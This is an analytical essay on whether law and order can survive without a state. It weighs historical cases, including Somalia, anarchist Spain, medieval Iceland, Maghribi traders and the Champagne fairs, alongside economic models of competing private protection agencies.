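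Much of the order came from *xeer*, the clans' customary law, which *Somalia after state collapse* (Powell, Ford and Nowrasteh, 2008) describes. Elders judge cases but cannot make new law, and a community stops consulting elders who ignore its customs. Wrongdoers pay their victims. A thief usually returns two animals for each one he stole, and the typical payment is 100 camels for killing a man and 50 for killing a woman. Every Somali belongs to a group of relatives, descended from the same great-grandfather, who must pay if he doesn't. They have good reason to keep him out of trouble, and can disown him if he causes too much. If a wrongdoer still resists, the elders can call on the clansmen to form a posse.

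Militias and private courts also helped keep order in Somalia. Menkhaus (2006), in *Governance without Government in Somalia*, observed that some strongmen had gone "from warlord to landlord". Once they owned property, they wanted security, but not necessarily a state that could tax them.

*Better off stateless* (Leeson, 2007) compared 18 indicators of Somalis' welfare in the last years of Barre's rule and in 2000–2005, and found that 14 had improved.

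| Indicator | 1985–1990 | 2000–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 46.0 | 48.5 |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 152 | 115 |
| People living on less than $1 a day | 60% | 43% |
| Telephones per 1,000 people | 1.9 | 14.9 |
| Adult literacy | 24% | 19% |
| School enrollment | 12.9% | 7.5% |
| Income per person | $836 | $600 |

Leeson doubts that income really fell, because managers of state firms exaggerated their output and much of that output was military equipment. He blames the decline in schooling on the loss of foreign aid, which had paid for nearly all education under Barre.

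The numbers are unreliable. Leeson reports that the share of babies with low birth weight fell from 16 percent to 0.3 percent, but the second figure is far below the rate in any rich country and is almost certainly an error. Powell and colleagues, using World Bank data, found that infant mortality did not change between 1990 and 2005.

The choice of dates also matters. Barre's last years included a civil war in the north, and Leeson's comparison leaves out the terrible war of 1991–92. It is therefore a fair comparison between a collapsing dictatorship and the anarchy that eventually followed, but someone deciding whether to get rid of a state would also have to count the people who died during the transition.

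Comparing Somalia with other countries helps only a little. Leeson found that it improved more than its neighbors on most of the measures he could check. However, Ethiopia, which also lost a brutal dictatorship in 1991 but got a new government, did better than Somalia on life expectancy and infant mortality. In Powell and colleagues' ranking of 42 African countries, Somalia rose from 37th to 18th in life expectancy and from 29th to 8th in telephone lines between 1990 and 2005, but remained near the bottom for vaccination. Its life expectancy rank probably rose partly because AIDS was killing huge numbers of people elsewhere in Africa and spread much less in Somalia.

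Somalis overseas also helped by sending home between $500 million and $1 billion a year. Leeson replies that Barre had made such transfers difficult, so their growth was partly due to his fall. Powell and colleagues add that Somalia improved more on most measures than four other African countries that received large sums. But the people who sent the money earned it in countries with working states.

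Fighting caused about 4 percent of deaths in Somalia in the calmer years. Leeson compares this with Mexico, where homicides were 3.6 percent of deaths. The comparison is misleading because Somalia's overall death rate was more than three times Mexico's. Somalia had 17 deaths per 1,000 people a year, so 4 percent comes to about 68 war deaths per 100,000 people a year. That is more than ten times the American murder rate and about an eighth of Pinker's average for nonstate societies.

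Protection was also unequal. Herders with strong clans did well, and in a 1998 survey of 84 livestock traders only 13 percent thought security was worse than in 1990. The farmers of the southern river valleys, many of them Bantu, whom other Somalis looked down on, lost land and property to warlords. They had suffered under Barre as well, but a system that relies on relatives to provide force gives little protection to people whose relatives are weak.

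The calm ended in 2006. An alliance of Islamic courts took over Mogadishu and became a de facto government, and Ethiopia then invaded to install a government that had formed in exile. An insurgency linked to al-Qaeda followed. Skaperdas (2014), in *Peter T. Leeson, Anarchy unbound*, a review of Leeson's later book, writes that almost 2.5 million of about 10 million Somalis were displaced and that Somali pirates disrupted world shipping for over a decade. Menkhaus (2012), in *Somalia's 20-Year Experiment in Hybrid Governance*, reports that even in 2012 the new central government could not extend its authority beyond much of the capital.

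Leeson points out that the worst disruptions after the civil war came when people were trying hardest to set up a government. He is right about the timing, but an order without an enforcer must be able to survive such attempts.

### Spain in 1936 and 1937

Market anarchists often cite Somalia, while social anarchists prefer Spain, where anarchists came closest to running a modern industrial society. When generals rebelled against the republic in July 1936, workers in Barcelona helped defeat the local garrison and seized its weapons. The anarchist union, the CNT, soon controlled much of Catalonia, a region of nearly three million people. Workers took over factories, trams and restaurants, and several hundred thousand people in neighboring Aragon joined farming collectives. George Orwell, who arrived in December, described in *Homage to Catalonia* (1938) a city where waiters looked customers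 in the eye and treated them as equals.

Anarchists used a great deal of force in Spain during the civil war. Armed committees and patrols searched houses and shot priests, landlords and suspected supporters of the generals. More than 8,000 people died in such killings in Catalonia during the war, most of them in the first months, though anarchists did not carry out all of the killings. In Aragon some peasants joined the collectives gladly, and others joined because an armed anarchist column was camped nearby. For a few months the militias could compel almost anyone in the places they held, so Spain is a poor example of people living without compulsion.

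The experiment lasted about a year. In November 1936 four members of the CNT became ministers in the national government, which wanted a single army to fight the war. Street fighting in Barcelona in May 1937 killed several hundred people and left the anarchists much weaker. That August, troops under the Communist commander Enrique Líster broke up the anarchist council that ran Aragon, along with many of the collectives. The anarchists' allies had ended most of the revolution before Francisco Franco's army conquered Aragon in 1938 and Barcelona in January 1939.

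### Conquest, strangers and better weapons

| Case | People | How long it lasted | Weapons | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuer | about 300,000 | at least a century, to 1930 | clubs, spears | British conquest |
| Tiv | nearly 1 million | until the early 1900s | bows, spears | British conquest |
| Angolan villages | unknown | credit trade in the 1800s | guns, mostly in the caravans | Portuguese conquest |
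| Southeast Asian hills | about 100 million today, far fewer before | up to 2,000 years | crossbows, spears, later muskets | modern states moved in |
| Somalia | about 10 million in 2014 | 1991 to 2006 | automatic rifles, heavy machine guns | the Islamic courts' takeover, then Ethiopian invasion |
| Anarchist Spain | about 3 million | about a year | rifles, machine guns, artillery | suppression by allies, then conquest |

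Outsiders ended most of these societies. In *Anarchy Unbound*, an online exchange, the economist Bruce Benson replies to Leeson that stateless communities are stable internally but vulnerable to groups that specialize in violence. Productive people often find it cheaper to pay such groups than to fight them. Skaperdas agrees about the danger and adds that self-governing communities tend to stay small, which makes them easier to subdue. A world without states could still produce conquerors, because the first states also grew up among stateless people.

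Order without a state is harder to keep in a large society, even when no one invades. The economist Dani Rodrik, in the same exchange, objects that self-enforcing agreements "do not scale up" and that no society has become prosperous without a state. The Tiv and the Somalis show that millions of people can share one set of customs, but each person still depended on a much smaller group that knew him and took responsibility for him, which most people in a modern city don't have.

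Customs that limit killing can also fail when weapons improve. Polly Wiessner and Nitze Pupu's *Toward Peace* (2012) examines the Enga, several hundred thousand people in the highlands of Papua New Guinea, where the state has little control. Enga clans had long fought with bows under customs that kept the number of deaths low. Around 1990 young men began to get shotguns and military rifles, and deaths in a typical war rose several times over. Elders and village courts brought the death toll back down, but this took about two decades, and thousands of people died in the meantime. People can learn from a disaster in this way only if enough of them survive it.

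Compensation has a similar limit. A Somali's relatives can raise the 100 camels owed for one death, and the threat of having to pay gives them a reason to watch him. If he killed 10,000 men, they would owe a million camels. No family has that many, so the threat would not deter him or his relatives.

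## How did private legal systems of the past make their judgments stick?

Medieval Iceland probably had the best-documented private-law system, one in which private parties brought cases and carried out the judgments. Icelanders wrote down their laws and described many lawsuits in their sagas. Settlers, mostly from Norway, founded Iceland's national assembly around 930, and the country had no king until its leading men submitted to the king of Norway in 1262–64.

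### A broken arm in Iceland

Iceland had one public official, the Lawspeaker, who recited the law at the assembly and had no executive power. Around forty chieftains handled most other public business. Gogłoza (2018) explains in *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order* that a chieftaincy was private property, which its holder could sell, give away or leave to an heir. It carried a vote in the lawmaking council and the right to appoint judges. Farmers chose which chieftain to follow, normally within their own quarter of the country, and could leave him by saying so before witnesses. A chieftain who lost his followers could no longer do the job, and some had to sell.

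Suppose a farmer named Thorstein breaks his neighbor Ketil's arm in a quarrel over hay. Ketil shows the injury to witnesses and summons Thorstein to the spring assembly, where three chieftains have each named twelve farmers as judges. A panel of neighbors states what happened. The penalty for a serious wound is outlawry, so Thorstein has good reason to bargain. Friends of both men persuade them to let arbitrators decide. The arbitrators award Ketil a sum of silver, and the matter is over if Thorstein pays it.

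If Thorstein refuses to pay, nobody comes to collect the silver. Ketil has to go back to court and sue him for breaking the settlement, and the judges can then declare him an outlaw. A lesser outlaw had to leave Iceland for three years. A full outlaw lost his property, and nobody could lawfully feed him, shelter him or carry him abroad. Anyone could kill him without owing his relatives anything. Two weeks after the assembly, Ketil and his supporters would ride to Thorstein's farm, hold a court of confiscation and divide up his property.

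The judges had no force of their own, but they decided who could lawfully use it. In *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law* (1979), the economist David Friedman argues that this was enough to isolate most outlaws. An outlaw's friends would be breaking the law if they fought for him. Each man they wounded could lead to another lawsuit, and if they refused to pay the awards, more people would join the coalition against them.

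A man with enough followers could still defy a court. In *Hrafnkel's Saga*, which is probably largely fiction, the chieftain Hrafnkel kills a shepherd for riding his horse. He offers the shepherd's father generous support but refuses arbitration, because it would treat the two of them as equals. The father hands the claim to his nephew Sam, who wins a sentence of outlawry only after two brothers from a powerful family across the country lend him men. Hrafnkel ignores the sentence and goes home, where Sam's party surprises him, takes his farm and spares his life. The judgment holds only until Hrafnkel gathers new followers some years later and takes the farm back. The brothers decline to help Sam a second time.

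### Selling a claim

Victims could transfer a claim to somebody else, who then prosecuted it as his own. Friedman stresses this rule because it gave strong people a reason to act for weak ones. Suppose a widow has a claim worth 100 ounces of silver and cannot collect it, while a chieftain could collect it all at a cost of 40. He profits if he pays her anything less than 60. If several chieftains want the claim, she will get close to 60. If only one dares to take on the defendant, she may have to accept 5. The wrongdoer loses 100 in either case, so the sale of claims can deter attacks on weak people even when it compensates them badly.

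Some sellers paid a great deal for help. In *Eyrbyggja Saga*, an old farmer named Thorolf wants compensation from his son, the chieftain Arnkel, who has killed Thorolf's slaves. A rival chieftain, Snorri, takes the case only after Thorolf gives him valuable woodland. In *Viking Age Iceland* (2001), the historian Jesse Byock sees chieftains like Snorri as advocates who profited from other people's disputes and usually preferred a compromise to a battle. In *Bloodtaking and Peacemaking* (1990), the legal historian William Ian Miller emphasizes the violence behind the compromises more. A lawsuit was often one move in a feud, and people accepted settlements partly because they feared revenge.

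Byock and Miller describe much the same institutions as Friedman, but they make Iceland look less like a market. What a victim could recover depended on relatives, friendships and the local balance of power as well as the strength of the claim.

### Who could use the system

Many market anarchists cite Iceland as a society of free farmers who chose their protectors. Gogłoza agrees that this fairly summarizes the rules but points out that they covered few people. In the early twelfth century, Iceland had 4,560 farmers with full rights in a population of about 60,000. Laborers and other dependents had to join a household, and they counted as followers of its master's chieftain. An able-bodied person without a household risked outlawry, and neighbors could castrate or kill such people without legal liability. Iceland also had slaves, probably until the mid-eleventh century, and debt slaves long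 after that.

Even the farmers were not equally free to choose. The historian Orri Vésteinsson believes that 2,500 farms had tenants by the twelfth century and that these tenants were free only in "the most technical sense", because they could not risk offending their landlords. Another historian, Jón Viðar Sigurðsson, thinks that there were fewer tenants and that they were fairly independent.

Gogłoza is just as critical of social anarchists, some of whom see early Iceland as a network of self-governing village communes. Individuals owned the farms, which usually stood a kilometer or more apart. Farmers did form local associations that organized poor relief, but only those with enough property could vote in them.

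This evidence shows that most Icelanders had little say in the system, but it doesn't show that judgments failed to hold among the farmers who had a say. For most other people, the head of the household had much of the power that officials have in a modern state.

Friedman argues that the system was also fairly peaceful. He estimates that even in the violent last half-century before 1262, roughly six Icelanders a year were killed by other Icelanders, about the same rate per head as among Americans in the 1970s. The true number was probably higher, because the estimate relies on sagas, which could easily omit a laborer's death. Gogłoza notes that saga writers were mainly interested in the larger farmers.

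### Why it ended

Historians offer three main explanations for the collapse. Power became concentrated because rich men could buy or inherit several chieftaincies. By the 1220s about half a dozen families controlled most of the country, and a farmer unhappy with his chieftain often had no other chieftain nearby to turn to. These families then fought each other for decades, with armies of hundreds of men.

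Some writers blame the church tithe, a property tax introduced in about 1097 that charged the rich a lower rate. A quarter of it went to the poorest farmers, but half paid for churches and priests. Chieftains owned many of the churches, so the tithe gave them an income that did not depend on keeping their followers happy.

Norway also put pressure on Iceland. King Haakon IV recruited leading chieftains as his retainers, set them against one another, and got them to promise to bring the country under his rule. The church supported him, and Icelanders depended on Norwegian ships for trade.

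The concentration of power probably did the most damage. A Norwegian king tried and failed to win over Iceland in the 1020s, when dozens of chieftains shared power, but Haakon later needed to win over only a handful. The tithe probably made the concentration worse, but chieftaincies were already private property before it was introduced in 1097, and the large-scale fighting began more than a century after that. This fits Papazyan's model, in which equality of power among many players is fragile.

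Iceland's courts operated for about three centuries without an enforcer of last resort, making Iceland an example of law in anarchy. But its rules allowed chieftaincies to be bought and sold, which let a few buyers end the competition among chieftains.

### The Maghribi traders

Ketil could at least ride to Thorstein's farm, but a merchant in Egypt whose agent cheated him in Sicily could do little in person. The Maghribis, Jewish traders from the Muslim lands west of Egypt, faced this problem constantly in the eleventh century. Hundreds of their letters and accounts survive because people left them in a storeroom, or geniza, of a synagogue in Old Cairo. An agent in Palermo might sell a cargo for 100 dinars, report a price of 80, and keep the difference.

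The economic historian Avner Greif argued that the traders policed their agents themselves. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), he described a "coalition" whose merchants hired only fellow members and refused to hire anyone who had cheated one of them. If a cheat later hired agents himself, they could cheat him without damaging their reputations.

Greif argued that even merchants whom an agent had never cheated had a reason to join the boycott against him, because they would have to pay a known cheat more to keep him honest. Suppose an agent can steal goods worth 100 and values each season at 90 percent of the one before. With a good name, he can always find another merchant when one stops needing him, so honest work at a wage of w per season is worth w/(1 − 0.9), or 10w. A wage of 10 is therefore enough to keep him honest.

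Now suppose everyone knows that he has cheated before. One merchant hires him anyway, but their business has a 20 percent chance of ending each season for some unrelated reason, and nobody else will hire him then. Honest work is now worth only w/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 3.6w, so the merchant must pay him 28 to keep him honest. Merchants therefore shun him out of self-interest, as long as each expects the others to do the same.

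Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie, two economists at Cambridge, rejected this account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (2008). They point out that the traders registered many of their partnerships in Jewish courts, also used Muslim courts, and took some debt disputes to the sultan. The authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. Some Maghribis also had Muslim partners, whom a boycott by Maghribis might not deter. News traveled so slowly that two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died.

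In *The Maghribi traders*, Greif (2012) replies that he never denied that the traders used courts. His question is whether courts kept overseas agents honest. According to Greif, the studies his critics cite together contain only four disputes over agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim ones, and they cite one of the four thirteen times in their footnotes. In an earlier reply, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008), he says that most of the critics' other examples come from the compulsory settling of dead traders' estates. He counts between six and ten Muslim agents and partners among at least 550 associates of two leading traders.

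The letters also contain signs of punishment by third parties. People accused Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, of embezzling a Maghribi's money. He complained that "no one has been repudiated as much as I have been", and he struggled to find partners afterward. In another dispute, a merchant in Egypt complained to a court several times about his agent in Tunisia, without result. He then threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" about it. People who owed the agent money stopped paying.

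Greif is more persuasive about agents. A judge in Cairo could hardly know what pepper had really sold for in Palermo, but other traders in Palermo might. Edwards and Ogilvie are right, though, that the traders were also subject to states. The Maghribis lived under Muslim rulers whose soldiers could compel any of them, and Abūn worried that the rumors would reach the authorities. Reputation curbed a kind of cheating that courts handled badly, but it did so among people who already lived under an enforcer.

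### The law merchant

In a very large market, traders cannot rely on letters to learn who has cheated. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models a solution based on the "law merchant", commercial law that merchants in medieval Europe supposedly developed for themselves. Its main example is the Champagne fairs, a yearly cycle of six fairs in northeastern France. In the model, traders never meet the same partner twice and know nothing about one another, but a judge keeps a list of traders who have not paid judgments against them.

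Before a deal, each trader pays the judge a fee to check the other's record. If one then cheats, the victim can complain, at a cost, and the judge awards damages. The cheat can refuse to pay, but the refusal goes on his record and nobody will trade honestly with him again. Traders who skip the check cannot complain later, which gives everyone a reason to check.

An honest deal earns 1 and cheating an honest partner earns α. Paying damages of J costs the cheat f(J), which may be more than J, because he may have to sell land or ship silver. With a discount factor of δ, everyone stays honest if

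(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ α − 1

and if J is at least as large as C. The left side is what a trader's future business is worth to him. Damages must cost the cheat at least as much as he gains by cheating, but no more than he would lose by leaving the market.

The system can deter even very tempting frauds. Suppose that an honest deal earns 1, cheating earns 7, a check costs 1/3, complaining costs 3, and half of any damages paid is lost before reaching the victim. If the cheat pays 6, he loses his extra gain, and the victim receives 3, just enough to cover the cost of complaining. Each future deal earns the cheat 2/3 after the check. With a δ of 0.9, his future business is worth 2/3 × 0.9/0.1, or 6, so he pays. With a δ of 0.8, it is worth only about 2.7, so he leaves with the money.

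Milgrom and colleagues' model is sound, but it describes the Champagne fairs badly. They allowed that a local lord might appoint the judges, but in their model no judge can force anyone to pay. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, found that the counts of Champagne ran four levels of public courts. From the 1170s the counts also appointed fair-wardens, who by the 1260s could fine people, confiscate their goods and imprison them. Merchants could use town and church courts as well. One priory's court, which had jurisdiction for the first seven days of an autumn fair, was so popular that it regularly sat until midnight on the last day.

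The counts used exclusion mainly against people beyond their reach. When men from Piacenza robbed Italian merchants on their way to the fairs in 1242–43, the count threatened to ban all of Piacenza's merchants from the fairs unless the city compensated the victims. He could not send his wardens to Italy, but he controlled a market that Piacenza's merchants valued.

The legal historian Emily Kadens doubts that a universal law merchant ever existed. In *The Myth of the Customary Law Merchant* (Kadens 2012), she argues that the most widespread commercial rules came from contracts and statutes, while customs varied from place to place. Local brokers helped traders manage these differences. In *Order within Law, Variety within Custom* (Kadens 2004), she argues that merchant customs worked within a framework of police power and might have failed without it. The fairs are therefore better evidence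 that several courts can compete for business under an enforcer than that large-scale trade can do without one, for which they are poor evidence.

### What these systems depended on

Exclusion works only against people whom others can identify. An Icelander who killed someone had to announce it promptly, and concealing the killing was a much more shameful crime. Everyone also needed a fixed home, and laborers renewed their arrangements with a householder during a few days each May. This may be one reason Icelanders treated vagrants so cruelly, since no householder answered for them. The Maghribis identified cheats through their letters, and Milgrom and colleagues' judge identifies them with a list.

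These systems also depended on money being able to compensate for most harm. A payment of silver could settle a claim for a broken arm, a stolen cargo or even a killing, if the victim's relatives agreed to take it. This worked only while wrongdoers could afford the award, as was true of the camels that Somalis paid.

Power had to be spread widely enough that other people could combine against a wrongdoer. Icelanders lost this protection when a few families took over. At the fairs, merchants could not overpower the count, but he earned so much from their visits that he had good reason to treat them fairly. This protection also weakened after the French crown took over Champagne in 1285. The crown's policies became less favorable to foreign merchants, and Edwards and Ogilvie blame those policies for the fairs' decline. Tax revenue from five of the fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 1,760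 around 1310.

Finally, wrongdoers had to value their place in the community, and somebody had to deal with those who did not. A merchant who lost his reputation could no longer do much harm because nobody would trust him with goods, but an outlaw could still use a sword. In *Grettir's Saga*, the outlaw Grettir the Strong survives for almost twenty years, partly by robbing farmers, until a private enemy leads a party to his island hideout and kills him. Icelanders could tolerate an outlaw for that long because he could kill only a few people at a time.

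## Would rival protection agencies stay rivals, or turn into a state?

Market anarchists want everyone to be able to choose among companies that sell protection, as Icelandic farmers chose among chieftains. People would buy protection much as they now buy car insurance, and could change agencies without moving house. The two best-known designs come from Murray Rothbard and David Friedman.

### How agencies would settle disputes

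Friedman (1995), in *The Machinery of Freedom*, imagines coming home to find his television gone. His agency's camera shows a man named Joe Bock carrying it out the door. The agency asks Joe to return the set and pay ten dollars for its trouble, and warns that otherwise six large employees will collect it in the morning. But Joe's own agency has promised to protect him from break-ins.

The agencies go to a private arbitrator rather than fight, because fighting would force them to pay their guards more for dangerous work and raise their prices, and a third company would take their customers. If the arbitrator finds against an agency's customer, the agency does not defend him. Friedman expects established agencies to agree on a court in advance with each of their rivals, so that a murderer cannot insist on a lenient judge after the crime.

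The courts would also compete by offering different laws. Suppose one agency's customers would together pay $40,000 a year to live without the death penalty, and another agency's customers would pay $20,000 a year to have it. The opponents' agency can pay the supporters' agency $30,000 a year to accept a court that never imposes it, and both sets of customers are better off.

In Rothbard's version, from *For a New Liberty* (1973), each side starts with its own court. If the courts disagree, the case goes to an appeals judge, and a decision that any two courts agree on is final. Rothbard wanted every court to follow one libertarian code. Friedman expects the law to follow what customers will pay for, and accepts in *My Response to David Osterfeld* that nothing guarantees a libertarian result. Both expect honest agencies to defeat one that turns to robbery.

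The economist Bryan Caplan, who admires Rothbard's chapter, argues on Econlib that such an arrangement could sustain itself once everyone expected it to last, but that many other outcomes could too. If the US government dissolved overnight, people would expect violent chaos, and their expectation would bring it about.

### When arbitration beats fighting

Suppose Anna accuses Ben of stealing her $10,000 truck. Her agency would win a fight with his 90 percent of the time. The evidence is weak, so an arbitrator would side with her only half the time. A fight would cost each agency $20,000 in injuries, damage and wages, and arbitration would cost each $500.

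On average, Anna's side would lose $11,000 by fighting (0.9 × 10,000 − 20,000) and gain $4,500 by going to arbitration (0.5 × 10,000 − 500). In general, the stronger agency does at least as well from arbitration if

c − a ≥ (p − q)V

where c is its cost of fighting, a is its cost of arbitration, p and q are its chances of winning the fight and the arbitration, and V is the value of what they are fighting over. Here the left side is $19,500 and the right side is $4,000.

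With the same costs and chances, fighting becomes the better choice for Anna's side once V passes $48,750. If she and Ben were disputing a mine worth $1 million, her side would expect $880,000 from a fight and $499,500 from arbitration. Ben's agency would probably expect this and give up most of the mine. The agencies would stay at peace, but the settlement would depend more on their strength than on the evidence.

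Friedman would answer that c is much higher, because clients leave an agency that turns their front yards into battlefields. If a fight drove away $500,000 worth of future business, Anna's agency would arbitrate over the mine as well. But Cowen and Sutter (2005), in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, expect customers to move toward agencies that win. They describe a dispute as a test of nerve in which each agency either challenges the other or backs down. An agency does best if it challenges and its rival backs down, and worst if both challenge. It therefore does better to back down whenever its rival seems certain to challenge, even if its own client is in the right. An arbitrator can announce who ought to back down, but the agencies can keep ignoring the ruling if each expects the other to ignore it.

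Customers would probably dislike both gun battles and an agency that always gives in. It is hard to guess which dislike would matter more without a modern market of this kind to observe. The theory also does little to explain why some agencies would be stronger than others. Ferejohn, Ginsburg and Holden (2020), in *Arbitration in Anarchy*, note that models of arbitration without a state typically start with strong and weak parties and do not explain how they became so.

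### Nozick's dominant agency

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that competition between protection agencies would leave nearly everyone in an area under a single system. Suppose two agencies disagree about a case and fight. If one of them usually wins, the other's clients switch to it. If each wins near its own headquarters, people move or switch until there is a border between them. If they are evenly matched, they get tired of fighting and set up a common court of appeal, which makes them parts of one system. Nozick thought protection was unusual because its value depends on how strong an agency is compared with its rivals. A slightly worse car still gets its owner to work, but an agency that loses to its rival cannot protect its clients from that rival's clients.

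A dominant agency is not yet a state, because some people still enforce their own rights. Nozick argued that the agency may forbid these independents from punishing its clients by unreliable methods. Anyone may forbid this, but only the dominant agency can enforce the ban, so it has a monopoly in practice. It then owes the independents compensation for leaving them less able to defend themselves. The cheapest way to compensate them is usually to protect them against its own clients. The agency now controls the use of force in its territory and protects everyone there, which makes it what Nozick called a minimal state. In his view, this state can arise without anyone planning it or violating anyone's rights.

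Rothbard objected that no real state had begun like this. The sociologist Charles Tilly's *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* supports him on the history, finding that Europe's state makers resembled racketeers more than parties to a contract. But Nozick only wanted to show that a state could arise justly.

Roy Childs, another market anarchist, made a better objection in 1977. If a new agency copies the dominant agency's methods exactly, the dominant agency can't call those methods unreliable. The dominant agency also has to charge more, because it protects the independents as well as its own clients. Its clients therefore leave for the newcomer, and the state dissolves as peacefully as it arose. Childs shows that Nozick's state has no right to remain a monopoly, though it might still remain one by shutting the newcomer down.

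### Cooperation and collusion

Market entry also matters if no single agency dominates. Long argues that agencies can share legal standards without becoming a monopoly, as long as new agencies are free to enter the market.

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that the market for protection would stay open to new agencies. A supermarket can do business without its rivals' cooperation, but few people would pay for an agency whose decisions all the other agencies ignored. A network of agencies would also need measures against outlaws, and these would work just as well against cheaper competitors. Cowen argues in *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy* that the network could therefore refuse to deal with newcomers, divide up the territory and begin to tax people.

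Such a boycott would cost a small newcomer far more per client than it would cost the network. Suppose each client has a 2 percent chance of a dispute in any year, and a dispute without arbitration costs an agency $5,000. If the newcomer has 1 percent of all clients, about 99 percent of its disputes will be with the network's clients. The boycott would then cost the newcomer $99 per client per year and the network $1.

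Friedman's main argument that the agencies would stay rivals is that there would be many of them. He guesses that the United States would have closer to 10,000 than three, because police forces that serve a million people already seem too big to be efficient. If some agencies began to act like a government, their customers would hire others. He also expects people who run businesses to want power less than politicians do. Cowen replies that today's many police forces still act together, and that the number of final arbiters matters more than the number of forces. He adds that if there were too many agencies to organize a cartel, there would also be too many to organize to punish renegades.

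Caplan (1993), in *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"*, thinks these two tasks are different. Agencies will avoid a violent agency without being forced to, because dealing with it is dangerous. But a member that refuses to arbitrate with an honest newcomer pays for the resulting conflict alone, while the whole network benefits. In the example above, it could save up to $5,000 by quietly making a deal with the newcomer. Caplan and Stringham (2003), in *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation*, base their reply to Cowen on this difference between cooperation that is self-enforcing and cooperation that is not. On this view, agencies could agree on standards without being able to keep members of a cartel in line.

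Caplan also expects the networks to be local and weak. Los Angeles might have twenty agencies that often deal with each other but rarely with agencies in Boston. An agency that lost its place in a network could still patrol streets and guard buildings.

Cowen and Sutter accept that collusion takes more organization than arbitration, but they think only a little more. A working network already has to decide who belongs, who may judge and when to expel a member. It could expel any member that made a deal with a newcomer. It could also stop hiring arbitrators who served the newcomer, which would make secret deals easier to catch. They think fixing prices would be harder, at least at first.

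Their best example is the National Collegiate Athletic Association, which American colleges formed in the early 1900s to make football less violent. In 1952 it approved penalties for colleges that paid their players, and competition from a rival association did not stop it. Colleges began paying players directly only in 2025, after athletes sued under antitrust law. Caplan's own example of healthy competition, credit cards, has a similar history. Visa and Mastercard barred their member banks from issuing American Express or Discover cards until US courts struck down the rules in the early 2000s.

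These cases favor Cowen and Sutter, because the networks did exclude rivals and courts backed by a state had to stop them. Caplan is right that people will avoid outlaws without being told to, but an agency has less reason to attack an armed outlaw agency, because it would bear the losses while every other agency benefited. Agencies organized well enough to share those losses could probably keep out competitors too. *Law as a Regulated Private Good*, by the economist Robin Hanson, proposes antitrust rules for private law, but somebody would have to be strong enough to enforce them against the cartel.

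### Lords who compete for territory

Friedman's agencies compete on price because their customers can leave. *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 2006) instead models lords who compete for territory that its inhabitants cannot leave.

In the simplest example, everyone is either a peasant or a bandit. A peasant who spends a share x of his time guarding his crops and the rest farming keeps a share x of what he grows. His income is x(1 − x), which is highest when he guards half the time. He then keeps a quarter of what he could grow by farming full-time. People turn to banditry until bandits earn no more than peasants, which happens in this example when half of them are bandits. The other half farm half the time, so total output is a quarter of what it would be if everyone farmed full-time.

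Peasants can protect themselves with less effort by working together, but each is tempted to leave the work to others. Suppose an hour of work on a village wall gives five times as much total protection as an hour spent guarding one's own door. In a village of ten, each person gets a tenth of that, which is half what they would get from an hour at their own door, so nobody works on the wall. Self-governing groups therefore have to be small, and small groups next to large predators devote so much effort to defense that their members are poorer than a lord's subjects. Konrad and Skaperdas found no lasting equilibrium in which such groups survive among competing lords.

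The lords hire guards to keep out bandits, and warriors to keep out other lords. They take as much from the peasants as they can. When there are more lords, they hire more warriors, but taxes don't fall. The lords' fighting uses up everything that shared protection saved, and output can fall below what it would be with only peasants and bandits.

The model omits modern representative government, but it fits places where a state is weak and gangs fight over neighborhoods. Unlike peasants, customers in Friedman's system could change protectors without moving, but only as long as the old agency let the new agency's guards in. A shopkeeper whose agency controls the street may have no more choice than a peasant.

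### Private states for the rich

Social anarchists think that market anarchists would privatize the state rather than abolish it. In *Libertarianism: Bogus Anarchy* (1994), Peter Sabatini argued that Rothbard would abolish only the public state and allow countless private ones, and that people with more capital would command more force. This fear has some historical basis. From the 1860s, Pennsylvania let railroads and coal companies employ their own police, who for decades helped break strikes and evict strikers' families. These police had the state's permission, so they are not a fair test of market anarchy, but they do show that private police may serve their employer's interests when one employer pays for them.

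Long replies that states make the rich more powerful because officials spend other people's money, so a few thousand dollars can persuade a politician to redirect millions. He adds that nonprofit groups already provide legal help and that poor victims could sell their claims, as Icelanders did.

Long has a point about corruption, but the objection also applies to honest agencies. Friedman writes that demand in a market for law comes "in dollars, not votes". Suppose a landlord would earn an extra $50,000 a year if he could evict tenants without notice. His thousand tenants hate the idea but can spare only $30 each, or $30,000 in total. If their agencies bargain as Friedman describes, the landlord gets the rule he wants. Friedman expects people to pay more to be left alone than others will pay to interfere with them. That may be true of laws against drugs, his main example, but it is less likely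 where interference is profitable.

### What better weapons would change

Weapons affect the cost of a fight and each side's chance of winning it. Suppose anyone can buy a $500 drone that destroys a $100,000 armored truck. Fighting would become expensive even for a strong agency, so more disputes would go to arbitration. The losing clients in Nozick's story would have less reason to join the winner, and Konrad and Skaperdas's lords would find it harder to collect from their peasants. The drones would also strengthen the case made by Friedman, who regards an armed population as the final safeguard against agencies that try to become a government. But the same drones would protect an outlaw agency from all the others.

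Other weapons could make a small lead decisive, in Hirshleifer's sense. Suppose Anna's agency can disarm Ben's overnight, with certainty, for $2,000. If arbitration still costs $500 and gives her an even chance of winning, her agency does better by attacking than by arbitrating when the dispute is over something worth more than $3,000.

Weapons that are expensive to develop would also favor large agencies. If the United States had ten thousand agencies, each would have about 34,000 clients. A defense system with a development cost of $1 billion would cost one of these agencies roughly $29,000 per client, but a single nationwide agency only about $3 per client. Friedman's guess about the number of agencies is based on the efficiency of ordinary police work, so it may not hold for agencies that need such systems.

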